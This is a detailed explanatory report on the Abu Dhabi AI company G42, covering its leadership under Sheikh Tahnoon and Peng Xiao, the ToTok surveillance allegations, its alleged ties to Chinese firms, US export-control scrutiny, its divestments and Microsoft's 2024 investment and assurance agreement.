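# G42 of Abu Dhabi: its founding, Peng Xiao, and the scrutiny of its Chinese ties

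## Who founded G42, who controls it, and what do its companies do?

G42, in full Group 42 Holding Ltd, is an artificial intelligence holding company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its subsidiaries run data centres, rent out computing power, build language models, analyse data for governments and police forces, and operate clinics. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, worked in the American software industry before he moved to the Gulf. The group had about 25,000 employees in 2024.

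Outside the Gulf, G42 drew most attention for its dealings with China. From 2023, US officials, newspapers and a committee of Congress questioned its links to the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei and other Chinese firms. They feared that American technology sold to Abu Dhabi might reach China. G42 said it would remove Chinese hardware and sell its Chinese investments, and in July 2026 the US government temporarily allowed it to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Much of the argument is about who controls the company.

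### Founding

G42 says it was founded in 2018, but accounts differ on who founded it. The Wire China, a business news magazine focused on China, wrote in November 2023 that Tahnoon did. Other profiles call Xiao the founder and group chief executive, though G42's website lists him only as group chief executive. Both accounts could be right if Tahnoon provided the political authority and Xiao the management. In 2021, Egon Durban of the American investment firm Silver Lake credited them in roughly this way, praising Tahnoon's leadership and a management team under Xiao.

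Tahnoon may also have become chairman only after G42 was founded. According to The Washington Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, he has chaired the company since 2021. In 2020 BuzzFeed News, in *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company*, had already placed G42 in an "opaque web of companies" linked to him.

G42's early customers were state bodies. The Washington Institute describes the company as essentially the arm that carries out a national strategy to make the UAE a leading AI nation by 2031. About a year after its founding, G42 signed a partnership with the Abu Dhabi Developmental Holding Company, which holds state-owned businesses. In 2020 it set up a joint venture called AIQ with the national oil company. During the pandemic it worked with Abu Dhabi's health department on testing and vaccination. It opened an office in Israel in 2020, the first UAE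 company to do so after the two countries established relations.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon has been national security adviser since February 2016 and one of Abu Dhabi's deputy rulers since March 2023. Gulf Business, in *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan*, lists him as chairman of G42, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (a sovereign wealth fund with about $1 trillion), and the conglomerates International Holding Company and Royal Group. Gulf Business puts the assets he oversees at more than $1.4 trillion, and TIME puts them at $1.5 trillion. Most of those assets belong to the state.

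Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also chairs MGX, the AI investment firm that the Abu Dhabi government launched in March 2024 with G42 and the sovereign investor Mubadala as founding partners. MGX raised close to $50 billion from investors in June 2026. In October the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported that Tahnoon had chaired the firm's third board meeting of the year. G42 and MGX sometimes buy together. In February 2025, for example, the Emirati telecoms group e& announced that it would sell its 40 per cent stake in G42's data-centre business to G42, MGX and Silver Lake.

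G42's chairman also oversees much of the UAE's security apparatus, which is likely to concern foreign governments more than state backing or a minister on the board would. Before selling the company sensitive technology, they will want to know whether it could refuse if the UAE's security services asked for access to customers' data or the use of its machines. Bill Marczak has studied G42 closely as a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance. He told The Wire China that the question was whether a capability supplied to G42 was for the company alone or "both for the company and for intelligence purposes."

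None of this is evidence of any particular misuse. The overlap can help a foreign government, because a promise from G42's chairman is close to a promise from the state. When White House officials wanted to complain about the company in June 2023, they could go to the national security adviser, who was also its chairman, as The Washington Institute notes. But it is hard for an outsider to find anyone in Abu Dhabi with both the authority to check on G42 and enough independence from it. Tahnoon chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which sets Abu Dhabi's policy in the field, and Xiao is a member, according to his profile at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi.

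### Shareholders and board

Journalists have described Tahnoon as G42's controlling shareholder. The company is private, and its outside investors have said little about the size of their stakes.

Mubadala took its stake in 2020 and, in the same transaction, transferred two companies to G42, the IT services firm Injazat and the data-centre operator Khazna. Silver Lake invested in April 2021. Its announcement, Silver Lake (2021), did not disclose the terms, but press reports said it paid $800 million for a minority stake. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024. G42 also lists the Dalio Family Office, which manages the money of the hedge-fund founder Ray Dalio, as an investor, but gives no date or amount.

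G42's investors have seats on its board. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala and is vice chairman of MGX, is a director. Durban represents Silver Lake, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, represents Microsoft. The other directors include Xiao, Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, and Martin Edelman, a partner at the American law firm Paul Hastings who is also general counsel of G42's US arm. Having three directors from American firms gives people in the United States a view into G42 that they lack with most Emirati groups. But a sceptic in Washington would not consider any of the three neutral, since two represent investors and the third works for G42.

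### Peng Xiao

Xiao went to college and graduate school in the United States and rose through MicroStrategy, a business software company in Virginia, where he served as chief technology officer and chief information officer. In 2015 he became chief executive of Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati firm DarkMatter that is unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. The Washington Institute reports that at some point he gave up his American citizenship and took Emirati citizenship. Foreign-born executives rarely hold Emirati passports, so his suggests that the state had come to trust him a great deal.

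Xiao's critics are most troubled by his years at Pegasus, which G42's official biography omits, skipping from MicroStrategy to the present. DarkMatter was a cybersecurity and surveillance company. A Reuters investigation in January 2019 found that it had recruited former operatives of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who spied on suspected militants, other governments and human rights activists. The US State Department later fined former American employees of DarkMatter for breaking arms export law. Under Xiao, Pegasus also opened a Beijing subsidiary and, in 2017, signed an agreement with Huawei.

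How closely G42 is tied to DarkMatter is disputed. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42 in a letter to the Commerce Department. G42 has said it has no connection to DarkMatter. The best-documented link between the companies is shared staff. BuzzFeed News found that several people, including Xiao, had worked for both, and The Wire China found that the chief technology officer of Presight, G42's data analytics company, had moved from MicroStrategy to Pegasus, as Xiao did. This is good evidence that a team moved from one company to the other, but it doesn't show whether either company ever owned a share of the other.

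Xiao now chairs the board of the healthcare company M42, according to its profile of him, and sits on the board of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in Abu Dhabi. In public he talks mostly about supply and markets. In July 2026, when G42 joined an alliance on open and secure AI started by the chip designer Nvidia, he said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). At a Dubai conference in October, he argued that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

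### ToTok

G42's first international controversy concerned ToTok, a phone app unrelated to TikTok. ToTok offered free messaging and video calls, a strong selling point in the UAE, where the government blocks some functions of WhatsApp and Skype. Users downloaded it millions of times within months of its launch in 2019. Most of them lived in the Emirates, but in December it was also among the most downloaded social apps in the United States.

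That month The New York Times reported, in an article The Independent also carried, that ToTok was a spying tool. US officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment told the Times that the Emirati government used the app to try to track every conversation, movement, relationship and appointment of the people who installed it. The Times concluded that Breej Holding, the company behind the app, was "most likely a front company" affiliated with DarkMatter. It also linked ToTok to Pax AI, an Abu Dhabi data-mining firm headquartered in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency.

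BuzzFeed News reported in 2020 that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder. The Wire China later wrote that G42 and Xiao both helped create the app.

G42's shareholding is a matter of record, but the evidence about where ToTok's data went is harder to check. Patrick Wardle, a former NSA hacker who examined the app for The New York Times, found that it appeared to be a lightly adapted copy of YeeCall, a Chinese messaging app. This is evidence of the software's origin, but it reveals little about what happened to the data. For that, the newspaper relied on current and former officials, traces the developers had left behind, and a security expert who said that senior Emirati officials had told him what the app was for. The current and former officials spoke of a classified document, which outsiders cannot read. But the allegation did not depend on hidden malicious code, because people who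 install a calling app routinely give it their contacts, location, microphone and camera, and whoever controls the service can misuse that access.

Google removed ToTok on a Thursday and Apple removed it the next day, after the newspaper's reporters had contacted both companies. The story ran that Sunday. Google cited only a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019). People who already had ToTok on their phones could keep using it.

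The Emirati government and the CIA at first declined to comment, and Breej Holding and Pax AI did not answer the reporters. By the end of the month, the government had denied using ToTok for mass surveillance (Paganini, 2019, *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*). Giacomo Ziani, one of the app's creators, defended it in an Associated Press interview published in The Star as *Co-creator defends suspected UAE spying app called ToTok* (2020). He said he had not known that people and companies linked to the project had ties to Emirati intelligence. G42 declined to comment to BuzzFeed News.

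In December 2019 a paid messaging service called Botim urged its users in the Emirates to switch to ToTok. Three years later G42 led a $500 million investment in Astra Tech, a Dubai company that later bought Botim and built a consumer app around it.

### Core42 and Inception

The two companies that matter most for the rest of G42's story are Core42, which supplies computing power, and Inception, which builds AI models and products. In October 2023 G42 formed Core42 by merging G42 Cloud, Injazat and Inception, which had begun as a research laboratory called the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence. A few months later, in 2024, G42 made Inception a separate company again, and Core42 kept the cloud business and the computers.

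Inception's best-known work is Jais, a language model for Arabic and English that it developed with MBZUAI and Cerebras, a California chip company. Jais came out in August 2023, shortly before the merger. The first version had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Its developers trained it on about 395 billion tokens, or fragments of text, of which about 116 billion were Arabic. They included so much English because far less Arabic text is available for training, and they expected some of what the model learned from English to carry over to Arabic. They released the model openly, so others could download and adapt it. A version with 30 billion parameters followed in November 2023, and in 2024 Inception released a family of Jais models with up to 70 billion.

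Cerebras also supplied the computer. Most AI developers link thousands of separate chips, whereas Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire wafer of silicon, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. In July 2023 G42 and Cerebras agreed to build a network of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy. The first cost about $100 million, and the Jais team used it for training. It was in Santa Clara, California, so G42 could use one of the larger AI machines of its day without anyone shipping chips to the Gulf.

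Core42 sells cloud services and AI computing, mainly to governments and regulated industries that want their data to stay under their own country's law, an arrangement known as a "sovereign" cloud. In February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE announced that Core42 would help it build such a cloud for the country's financial sector. In 2025 G42 and DataOne agreed to create an AI data centre in France with Core42's infrastructure and chips from the American company AMD. Inception sells products to organisations, and in May 2026 it launched InceptionClaw, an AI assistant for businesses.

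### The other companies

Presight analyses large amounts of data for governments, police forces and companies. In 2025 it signed a $190 million contract for a "smart city" system in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan. It has been listed on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange since March 2023, when its share sale raised about $496 million.

Khazna runs data centres. It had three, with a combined capacity of 40 megawatts, when G42 acquired it in 2020. A merger with e&'s facilities then brought the network to 12 sites with a projected 300 megawatts.

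M42, G42's healthcare business, was formed from G42 Healthcare and Mubadala Health and launched in April 2023. It reports more than 20,000 employees and over 480 clinics in 26 countries. If G42's total headcount includes M42's staff, most G42 employees work in healthcare.

The group also includes the cybersecurity firm CPX and Space42, which combines satellite communications with mapping.

### Why the company depends on Washington

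G42's computing business depends on buying advanced AI chips, most of which American companies design. That exposes it to US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It considers both the buyer and the risk of diversion, in which an approved buyer passes the technology on to someone who is not approved. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that, as SpaceWar summarises it, cannot obtain US items and technologies without government authorisation. BIS often refuses that authorisation. In January 2024, the Select Committee asked whether G42 and 13 of its subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the list. A listing would have put at risk G42's supply of new chips and its business with American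 partners such as Microsoft and Dell, both of which the committee named in its letter. Since July 2026, Core42 has been a BIS-approved entity, able to receive advanced chips without a licence, but BIS can withdraw that status.

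## What ties to China were alleged, and how strong is the evidence?

The Select Committee's letter about the Entity List treated G42's dealings with China as a single problem, but they are easier to judge separately. Buying from Chinese firms or investing in them is generally legal, and many large technology companies do both. Diversion becomes a risk when a Chinese partner gets close enough to American technology that it might obtain some. Proving diversion requires showing which technology was transferred and to whom. By the end of 2023, there was ample evidence that G42 did business with Chinese firms and good reason to worry about diversion, but nobody had publicly proved that it had happened.

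### Business done in the open

G42 advertised many of its Chinese partnerships, especially in medicine. Its work with BGI, a Shenzhen gene-sequencing company, began in December 2019, when Abu Dhabi's health department announced a programme to sequence the population's genomes. In 2020 the two companies opened a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi. G42 boasted that they had built it in 14 days and that it could run tens of thousands of tests a day, more than any other laboratory outside China.

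That summer G42 tested a COVID-19 vaccine from Sinopharm, a Chinese state-owned drug company, in a late-stage trial with more than 43,000 volunteers. In March 2021 the partners formed a joint venture to make the vaccine in the UAE, where G42 planned a plant that could produce 200 million doses a year. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *H.H.Abdullah bin Zayed, Chinese FM launch 'Life Sciences and Vaccine Manufacturing'* (2021), the Emirati and Chinese foreign ministers launched the project together. G42 had a close relationship with a Chinese state company, and both governments were proud of it. But the know-how in this case moved from China to the Gulf, and the vaccine plant did not give anyone access to American chips.

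BGI worried American officials more, because its business is genetic data. In spring 2020 the UAE donated 250,000 COVID test kits to Nevada. A Homeland Security attaché in Abu Dhabi warned the state not to use them, citing concerns about patient privacy and "G42's relationship with the Chinese government and BGI", according to emails that the Associated Press obtained and described in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada warned not to use Chinese COVID tests*. The governor's office recommended stopping the tests the same day. The hospital that received the kits said it never used them because they didn't work with its equipment.

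The emails show that officials were uneasy about G42 by April 2020, but they don't show that anyone's genetic data reached China. US intelligence agencies had warned that foreign powers could exploit test samples, but offered no public evidence. BGI said it had no access to patients' samples or data, and the UAE said it did not share genetic data with the company. In March 2023 BIS put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that their genetic work would contribute to surveillance by the Chinese government. The listing made G42's partnership with BGI look riskier in hindsight, but it was not a finding against G42.

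Huawei's role is more directly relevant to chips because it helped build G42's computing infrastructure. In November 2023, Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, acknowledged that the company was moving away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). He did not name the supplier, but US officials named Huawei. The Wall Street Journal later valued the Huawei equipment that G42 removed at $150 million, according to Nasha Niva's summary of its investigation, *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*.

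The alleged ties went beyond equipment. The Wired feature *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune* describes Huawei engineers moving freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technology sites as they designed centres for training AI. If accurate, this matters more than the servers, because an engineer who knows a building and its network is well placed to reach whatever the owner installs there next. It is evidence of opportunity, but it doesn't show that any engineer took anything.

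G42 also invested in China. Early in 2023 its $10 billion investment fund, 42X, bought a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. The Wire China found that the fund had also invested in a subsidiary of the online retailer JD.com and had hired a former JD.com executive to run a Shanghai office. A stake of that size in a company as large as ByteDance brings little influence, and buying shares does not require handing over technology. The purchase is more useful as evidence of G42's intentions, because the company later said it had begun turning away from Chinese firms in 2022, before it bought the stake.

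### Companies and people in the registers

In November 2023, The Wire China examined Chinese corporate records, partly through the data platform WireScreen, and found two G42 subsidiaries, G42 Shanghai Investment and Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. He had been chief operating officer of Yitu Technology, a Chinese AI company that the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the surveillance and oppression of Uyghurs.

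The records also connect G42 to Pegasus, the company Xiao ran before it. Xiao was executive director of Pegasus Technology Beijing, and its supervisor, Li Xiaoxu, was also general manager of G42's Beijing Qingzi. Xiao was vice chairman of HeyGears, a 3D-printing firm in Guangzhou in which G42 invested in 2019.

This is good evidence of its kind because anyone can check it without relying on an unnamed official. The registers show that G42 had a permanent presence in China and that at least one manager held posts in both G42's network and Pegasus's. But they list officers and owners and reveal almost nothing about what a company does, and The Wire China could not establish what Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary did. Zhang's old job also proves nothing about his conduct at G42, since the US sanctions targeted Yitu. The magazine was careful about such inferences. It traced a newer venture by the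 two former Huawei executives behind YeeCall, the messaging app that ToTok drew on, and reported finding no connection to G42 or Xiao.

The agreement that Pegasus signed with Huawei in 2017 is better documented, because the companies publicised it. It was a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions rather than binding duties. Security MEA's *Pegasus and Huawei sign a global strategic MoU* (2017) describes a plan to combine Pegasus's data analysis software with Huawei's data platform and its "Public Safety Cloud", and to sell the result to cities. Xiao said he was excited to bring Pegasus's software "to the Huawei platform", according to Zawya (2017). So a company under Xiao had agreed to develop surveillance products with Huawei, but this was a year before G42 was founded and two years before the United States began restricting Huawei's access to American technology.

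### What officials said about the intelligence

In *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China*, published in The New York Times on 27 November 2023, Mazzetti and Wong reported that the CIA and other agencies had circulated warnings within the US government about G42's work with Huawei and other large Chinese companies. Officials feared that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. Two officials familiar with the intelligence reports said the agencies had also warned that genetic data from "millions of Americans and others" might reach Beijing. The agencies had looked closely at Presight, whose police software was nearly identical to products popular with the Chinese police.

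The CIA also wrote a classified profile of Xiao. Mazzetti and Wong described its conclusions as unclear, so the profile is weak evidence against him. An intelligence service may profile a foreign executive because it distrusts him or because its government is about to negotiate with him.

The evidence that senior officials took the matter seriously is much stronger. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised it with Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023. CIA director William Burns, commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior technology official, discussed it with the Emiratis on separate trips. About a dozen people familiar with the talks told the reporters that the administration had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies and had mentioned sanctions. A council spokeswoman, speaking on the record, declined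 to discuss G42 specifically. She confirmed "strong concerns" about Chinese efforts to acquire sensitive American technology and data, and welcomed "progress to date".

To judge whether the concerns were justified, readers have to trust people who have seen documents that the public cannot. Mazzetti and Wong stressed how hard it is for intelligence agencies to tell whether a foreign company with commercial ties to China is also linked to its military or spies. Later accounts don't settle the question. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that US intelligence believed Beijing was trying to use its relationship with G42 to obtain American technology and AI research. That belief is about China's intentions, and is consistent with G42 being either a willing partner or a target.

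US officials also believed that G42 was hiding the extent of its work with China. G42 had announced many partnerships, but it may not have announced all of them. According to Nasha Niva's account of the Journal's findings, US intelligence later found facts that contradicted Xiao's assurances about breaking with Chinese partners, and the problems disappeared after the CIA raised them with him or with Emirati officials. If this account is right, US officials had some reason not to take G42's word.

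The Times report also contains some weak evidence against the allegations. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said that no American official had raised concerns about G42 with his company, which was building supercomputers with G42 while holding contracts with the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Department of Energy. If the government had thought G42 was already passing on American technology, it would have had good reason to warn him, but it may have kept quiet to protect delicate negotiations.

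Xiao responded two days after publication, at a conference in Abu Dhabi. According to Gordon, he said he had not finished reading the article and that G42 made sure no sensitive information leaked from its data-centre link with the United States. But he conceded that the company loses control once "data or models get to your clients". That loss of control is why export officials worry about diversion even when they trust the first buyer.

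### Gallagher's letter

Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, wrote to Raimondo on 3 January 2024, and the committee released the letter on 9 January. His accusations went well beyond the Times report. He wrote that G42 "works extensively" with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned entities. He also accused Xiao of running, or being affiliated with, a network of companies in the UAE and China that develop dual-use (civilian and military) technology. According to the Select Committee, those companies "materially support" human rights abuses and military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian research and industry to serve its armed forces.

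Gallagher argued that hardware and software from G42's American partners might be diverted to its affiliates in China, and that Huawei might gain access to advanced hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country, sending only data across the border. Gallagher similarly feared that BGI could use G42's computing power to analyse genetic data it had already collected.

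Gallagher also raised concerns about universities. In June 2023, G42 had signed a research agreement with Petuum, an AI company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. Petuum's founder and Xiao both held leadership posts at MBZUAI. Gallagher asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using such connections for illicit technology transfer. In the letter, he also accused Song-Chun Zhu, a scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020, of doing research funded by the US Defense Department while taking part in a Chinese government talent programme. He linked Zhu to G42 through joint research with Inception. On its web page *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused a scientist of stealing research, a charge Gallagher did not make in the letter itself. Neither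 document identifies any research that passed between Zhu and G42.

Gallagher attributed his central claim, about Xiao's network, to "documents reviewed by the Committee", which he did not publish with the letter. He cited Zhu's connections the same way. The letter's footnotes refer mostly to newspapers and news agencies, along with a report from a Georgetown University research centre. One footnote cites the Times article by Mazzetti and Wong, so to that extent the letter and the article are not independent confirmations of the same fact. The unpublished documents could be strong evidence or little more than the registers that The Wire China had searched.

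Gallagher's request was more cautious than the accusations, as he asked the Commerce Department only to examine whether the companies belonged on the Entity List, and to explain why by 2 February if it decided that any did not. Ten of the 13 subsidiaries and affiliates he named were in mainland China or Hong Kong, including YeeCall and HeyGears, in which G42 was an investor. Six of the 13 were DarkMatter companies or the Beijing arm of Pegasus, so their inclusion depended on a corporate connection that G42 denies.

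G42 responded on 11 January, according to Cabral's article *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*. In its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*, the company "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It acknowledged partnerships with "some Chinese companies" and called them standard practice for a global technology business. It added that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technologies had been to align fully with American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies.

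G42's denial is firm on military ties, for which Gallagher had published no direct evidence. The rest of the denial is less convincing. G42 had a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned company, so it could hardly deny every connection to the Chinese state. Its claim about 2022 is also hard to reconcile with its ByteDance purchase in 2023, though G42 could reply that a social media investment falls outside "advanced technologies". In December 2023 Xiao told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported, that "we are in a position where we have to make a choice", which suggests G42 was still making the change. Al Kaissi's account fits the record better: G42 began talking to Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure in late 2022 and was still moving off Chinese hardware a year later.

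### The missile report

The most serious allegation came out in October 2025. The Financial Times reported that US spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

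Some parts of this story are better supported than others. India.com's *THIS Muslim Country supplied India's biggest enemy technology* (2025) reports that six people familiar with the intelligence supported the general account that G42's technology had helped to improve the missiles. Only two said that the technology had gone to Huawei. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports that two also said it included software to optimise the missiles' flight. The rest of what G42 allegedly supplied remains unspecified. Six sources are a respectable number for a story about secret intelligence, but people who have all read the same intelligence do not independently confirm the transfer, and if the original information was wrong, they would all be wrong.

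Officials who accepted the intelligence disagreed about what it meant, and some in Washington were much less alarmed than others. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the People's Liberation Army would use the technology. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025) repeats one former official's remark that "Intel was flashing red." It also quotes a former CIA expert who said that China had spent the 2010s building missiles, including the PL-15 and PL-17, that outranged their American equivalents. G42 was founded in 2018, so it could at most have helped China extend a lead it already had.

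G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent". It is reasonable to question motive, because the report appeared while the Trump administration was deciding whether G42 should receive advanced chips directly, and former Biden officials who opposed this had a reason to speak. But people with a motive can still be telling the truth, and outsiders can't check either the allegation or the company's denial. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, but described G42's involvement as unconfirmed.

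Middle East Eye noted that the UAE may not have broken any law. American export controls cover American items and some foreign products made with American technology. If G42 developed the flight software itself and those controls did not cover it, giving it to Huawei would not have been diversion. The consequences for American pilots would be just as serious, but the episode would be better evidence of G42's judgement and loyalties than of whether it keeps its promises about imported chips.

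Some later accounts say the technology G42 allegedly provided was American. *American National Security FOR SALE*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, says US intelligence officials had "reportedly caught the firm providing U.S. technology" that improved Chinese missiles. Its footnote cites only the Financial Times article. As Middle East Eye and India.com recount that article, its sources spoke of technology from G42 and did not call it American.

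## What did G42 change, and who checked?

By the time Gallagher wrote to Raimondo, G42 had said publicly that it would break with its Chinese suppliers. It presented this as a business decision, but it had also made promises to the US government. In spring 2023 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to Nasha Niva's summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. When Tahnoon visited Washington that June, he agreed to a list of US demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024) reported that G42 and BIS reached an understanding that year, under which the company would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures.

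Bloomberg called the arrangement secret, and its terms remain unclear. Outsiders can compare G42's actions with its public statements, but not with its private promises.

### The Huawei equipment

Xiao announced the break in December 2023. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times. He also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese AI companies are "not leaders in this domain." Under the new policy, G42 would phase out its purchases from Huawei, according to *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023).

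As part of its April 2024 deal with Microsoft, G42 agreed to strip Chinese gear out of its operations, a bigger step than ending new purchases. Reports still differed on how far the work had gone. In May, The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024), citing Politico, said only that G42 had "signaled a willingness" to replace hardware from Huawei and other Chinese vendors.

The best public evidence that the removal took place is in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, written by four researchers who visited the country in late 2024. Microsoft officials told them that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers removing and discarding Huawei equipment. This is better evidence than G42's word alone, but it is second-hand and comes from one of G42's investors. The researchers also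 toured a G42 data centre and found no evidence against G42 and Microsoft's claim that its security matched normal American commercial standards, though a tour of one building couldn't establish what remained in the others.

A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, whereas the Journal valued the Huawei equipment at $150 million. The larger figure covers every Chinese supplier, and one G42 representative admitted that much of the equipment had depreciated significantly. The figures could both be roughly right if G42 was counting purchase prices. But G42 also had a reason to prefer the larger number, because giving up more expensive equipment would be more persuasive in Washington.

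The CSIS researchers found it odd that China had not complained publicly, since it had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment. They speculated that the two governments might have a quiet agreement. China may instead have decided that one company's servers did not justify a dispute with a country with which it had $82 billion in non-oil trade in 2023.

Their other, more concrete doubt concerns the state-owned telecoms group e&, which was still working with Huawei and signed a new memorandum with it in February 2024 that covered data centres. At the time, e& still held its 40 per cent stake in Khazna, which builds most of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. G42's promises did not bind its partner e&, though this doesn't mean Huawei had access to those buildings.

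### Where the Chinese investments went

In February 2024 G42's 42X Fund said it had "divested from all its investments in China". According to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*, the fund would not discuss individual deals, but two people with knowledge of the matter said it had sold its ByteDance shares. Xiao then told Bloomberg that the company no longer needed "any physical China presence" (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). Gallagher, who had raised the Entity List a month earlier, said he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure to Chinese companies (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*).

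A G42 representative later gave the CSIS researchers an earlier date and named more companies, saying G42 had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. XFusion, a server maker, and Honor, a phone maker, both began as Huawei businesses. If that date is right, G42 had already sold its ByteDance stake when Xiao spoke to the Financial Times in December, although Confino still listed the stake among the company's holdings that week.

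None of these statements named a buyer. In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the management of the 42X Fund. Bloomberg described the fund as still having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, which suggests that the Chinese assets stayed in the fund when Lunate took over its management. It is unclear whether Lunate bought the fund or only managed it, and whether any money changed hands. Lunate declined to comment, and the fund's representatives did not respond.

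Tahnoon also oversees Lunate. Bloomberg calls it a unit of International Holding Company, which he chairs, while The Circuit's *Lunate's $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* describes it as a subsidiary of Chimera. Under either description, Lunate's ownership traces to Royal Group, Tahnoon's private investment firm, which owns Chimera and a majority of International Holding Company. Bloomberg also identifies Royal Group as G42's parent company.

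Lunate had another connection to 42X. G42 had set up the fund in 2022 with the Abu Dhabi Growth Fund, which was created by a sovereign wealth fund that Tahnoon chairs. Lunate absorbed the Growth Fund after launching, so it may have inherited the Growth Fund's place in 42X before it took over G42's.

G42 could still truthfully say that it had divested, provided it no longer owned any part of the fund. The transfer also had some practical value, because it took G42's managers out of routine dealings with Chinese companies. But it is poor evidence that the man who controls G42 had chosen between the United States and China, because moving the fund to Lunate kept the assets under his control. Selling to an unrelated buyer would have ended his interest in the Chinese companies and any influence it gave Beijing over him.

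The transfer mattered more for G42's credibility than for the risk of diversion. Bloomberg reported that the move raised questions about whether G42 was keeping to the spirit of its deal with the Biden administration, and that some in the Pentagon doubted the company would ever separate entirely from China.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would join G42's board. G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and the companies would support a $1 billion fund to develop AI skills in the region. The agreement followed about a year of talks. Smith told Bloomberg that Microsoft had received "strong encouragement from the US government".

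The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a binding contract between Microsoft and G42, drafted in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Each company gives security assurances to its own government, and the two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

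The safeguards were not public when Reuters reported on them, so this account relies on the companies and the press. Microsoft (2025) says both companies must meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and the vetting of customers. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* adds that G42 must get permission before sharing its technologies with other governments or militaries, and may not use the technology for surveillance. Microsoft can audit G42's use of the technology. Microsoft executives told Reuters that G42 must also find out who is using Microsoft's technology and prevent Chinese firms from training AI models with it.

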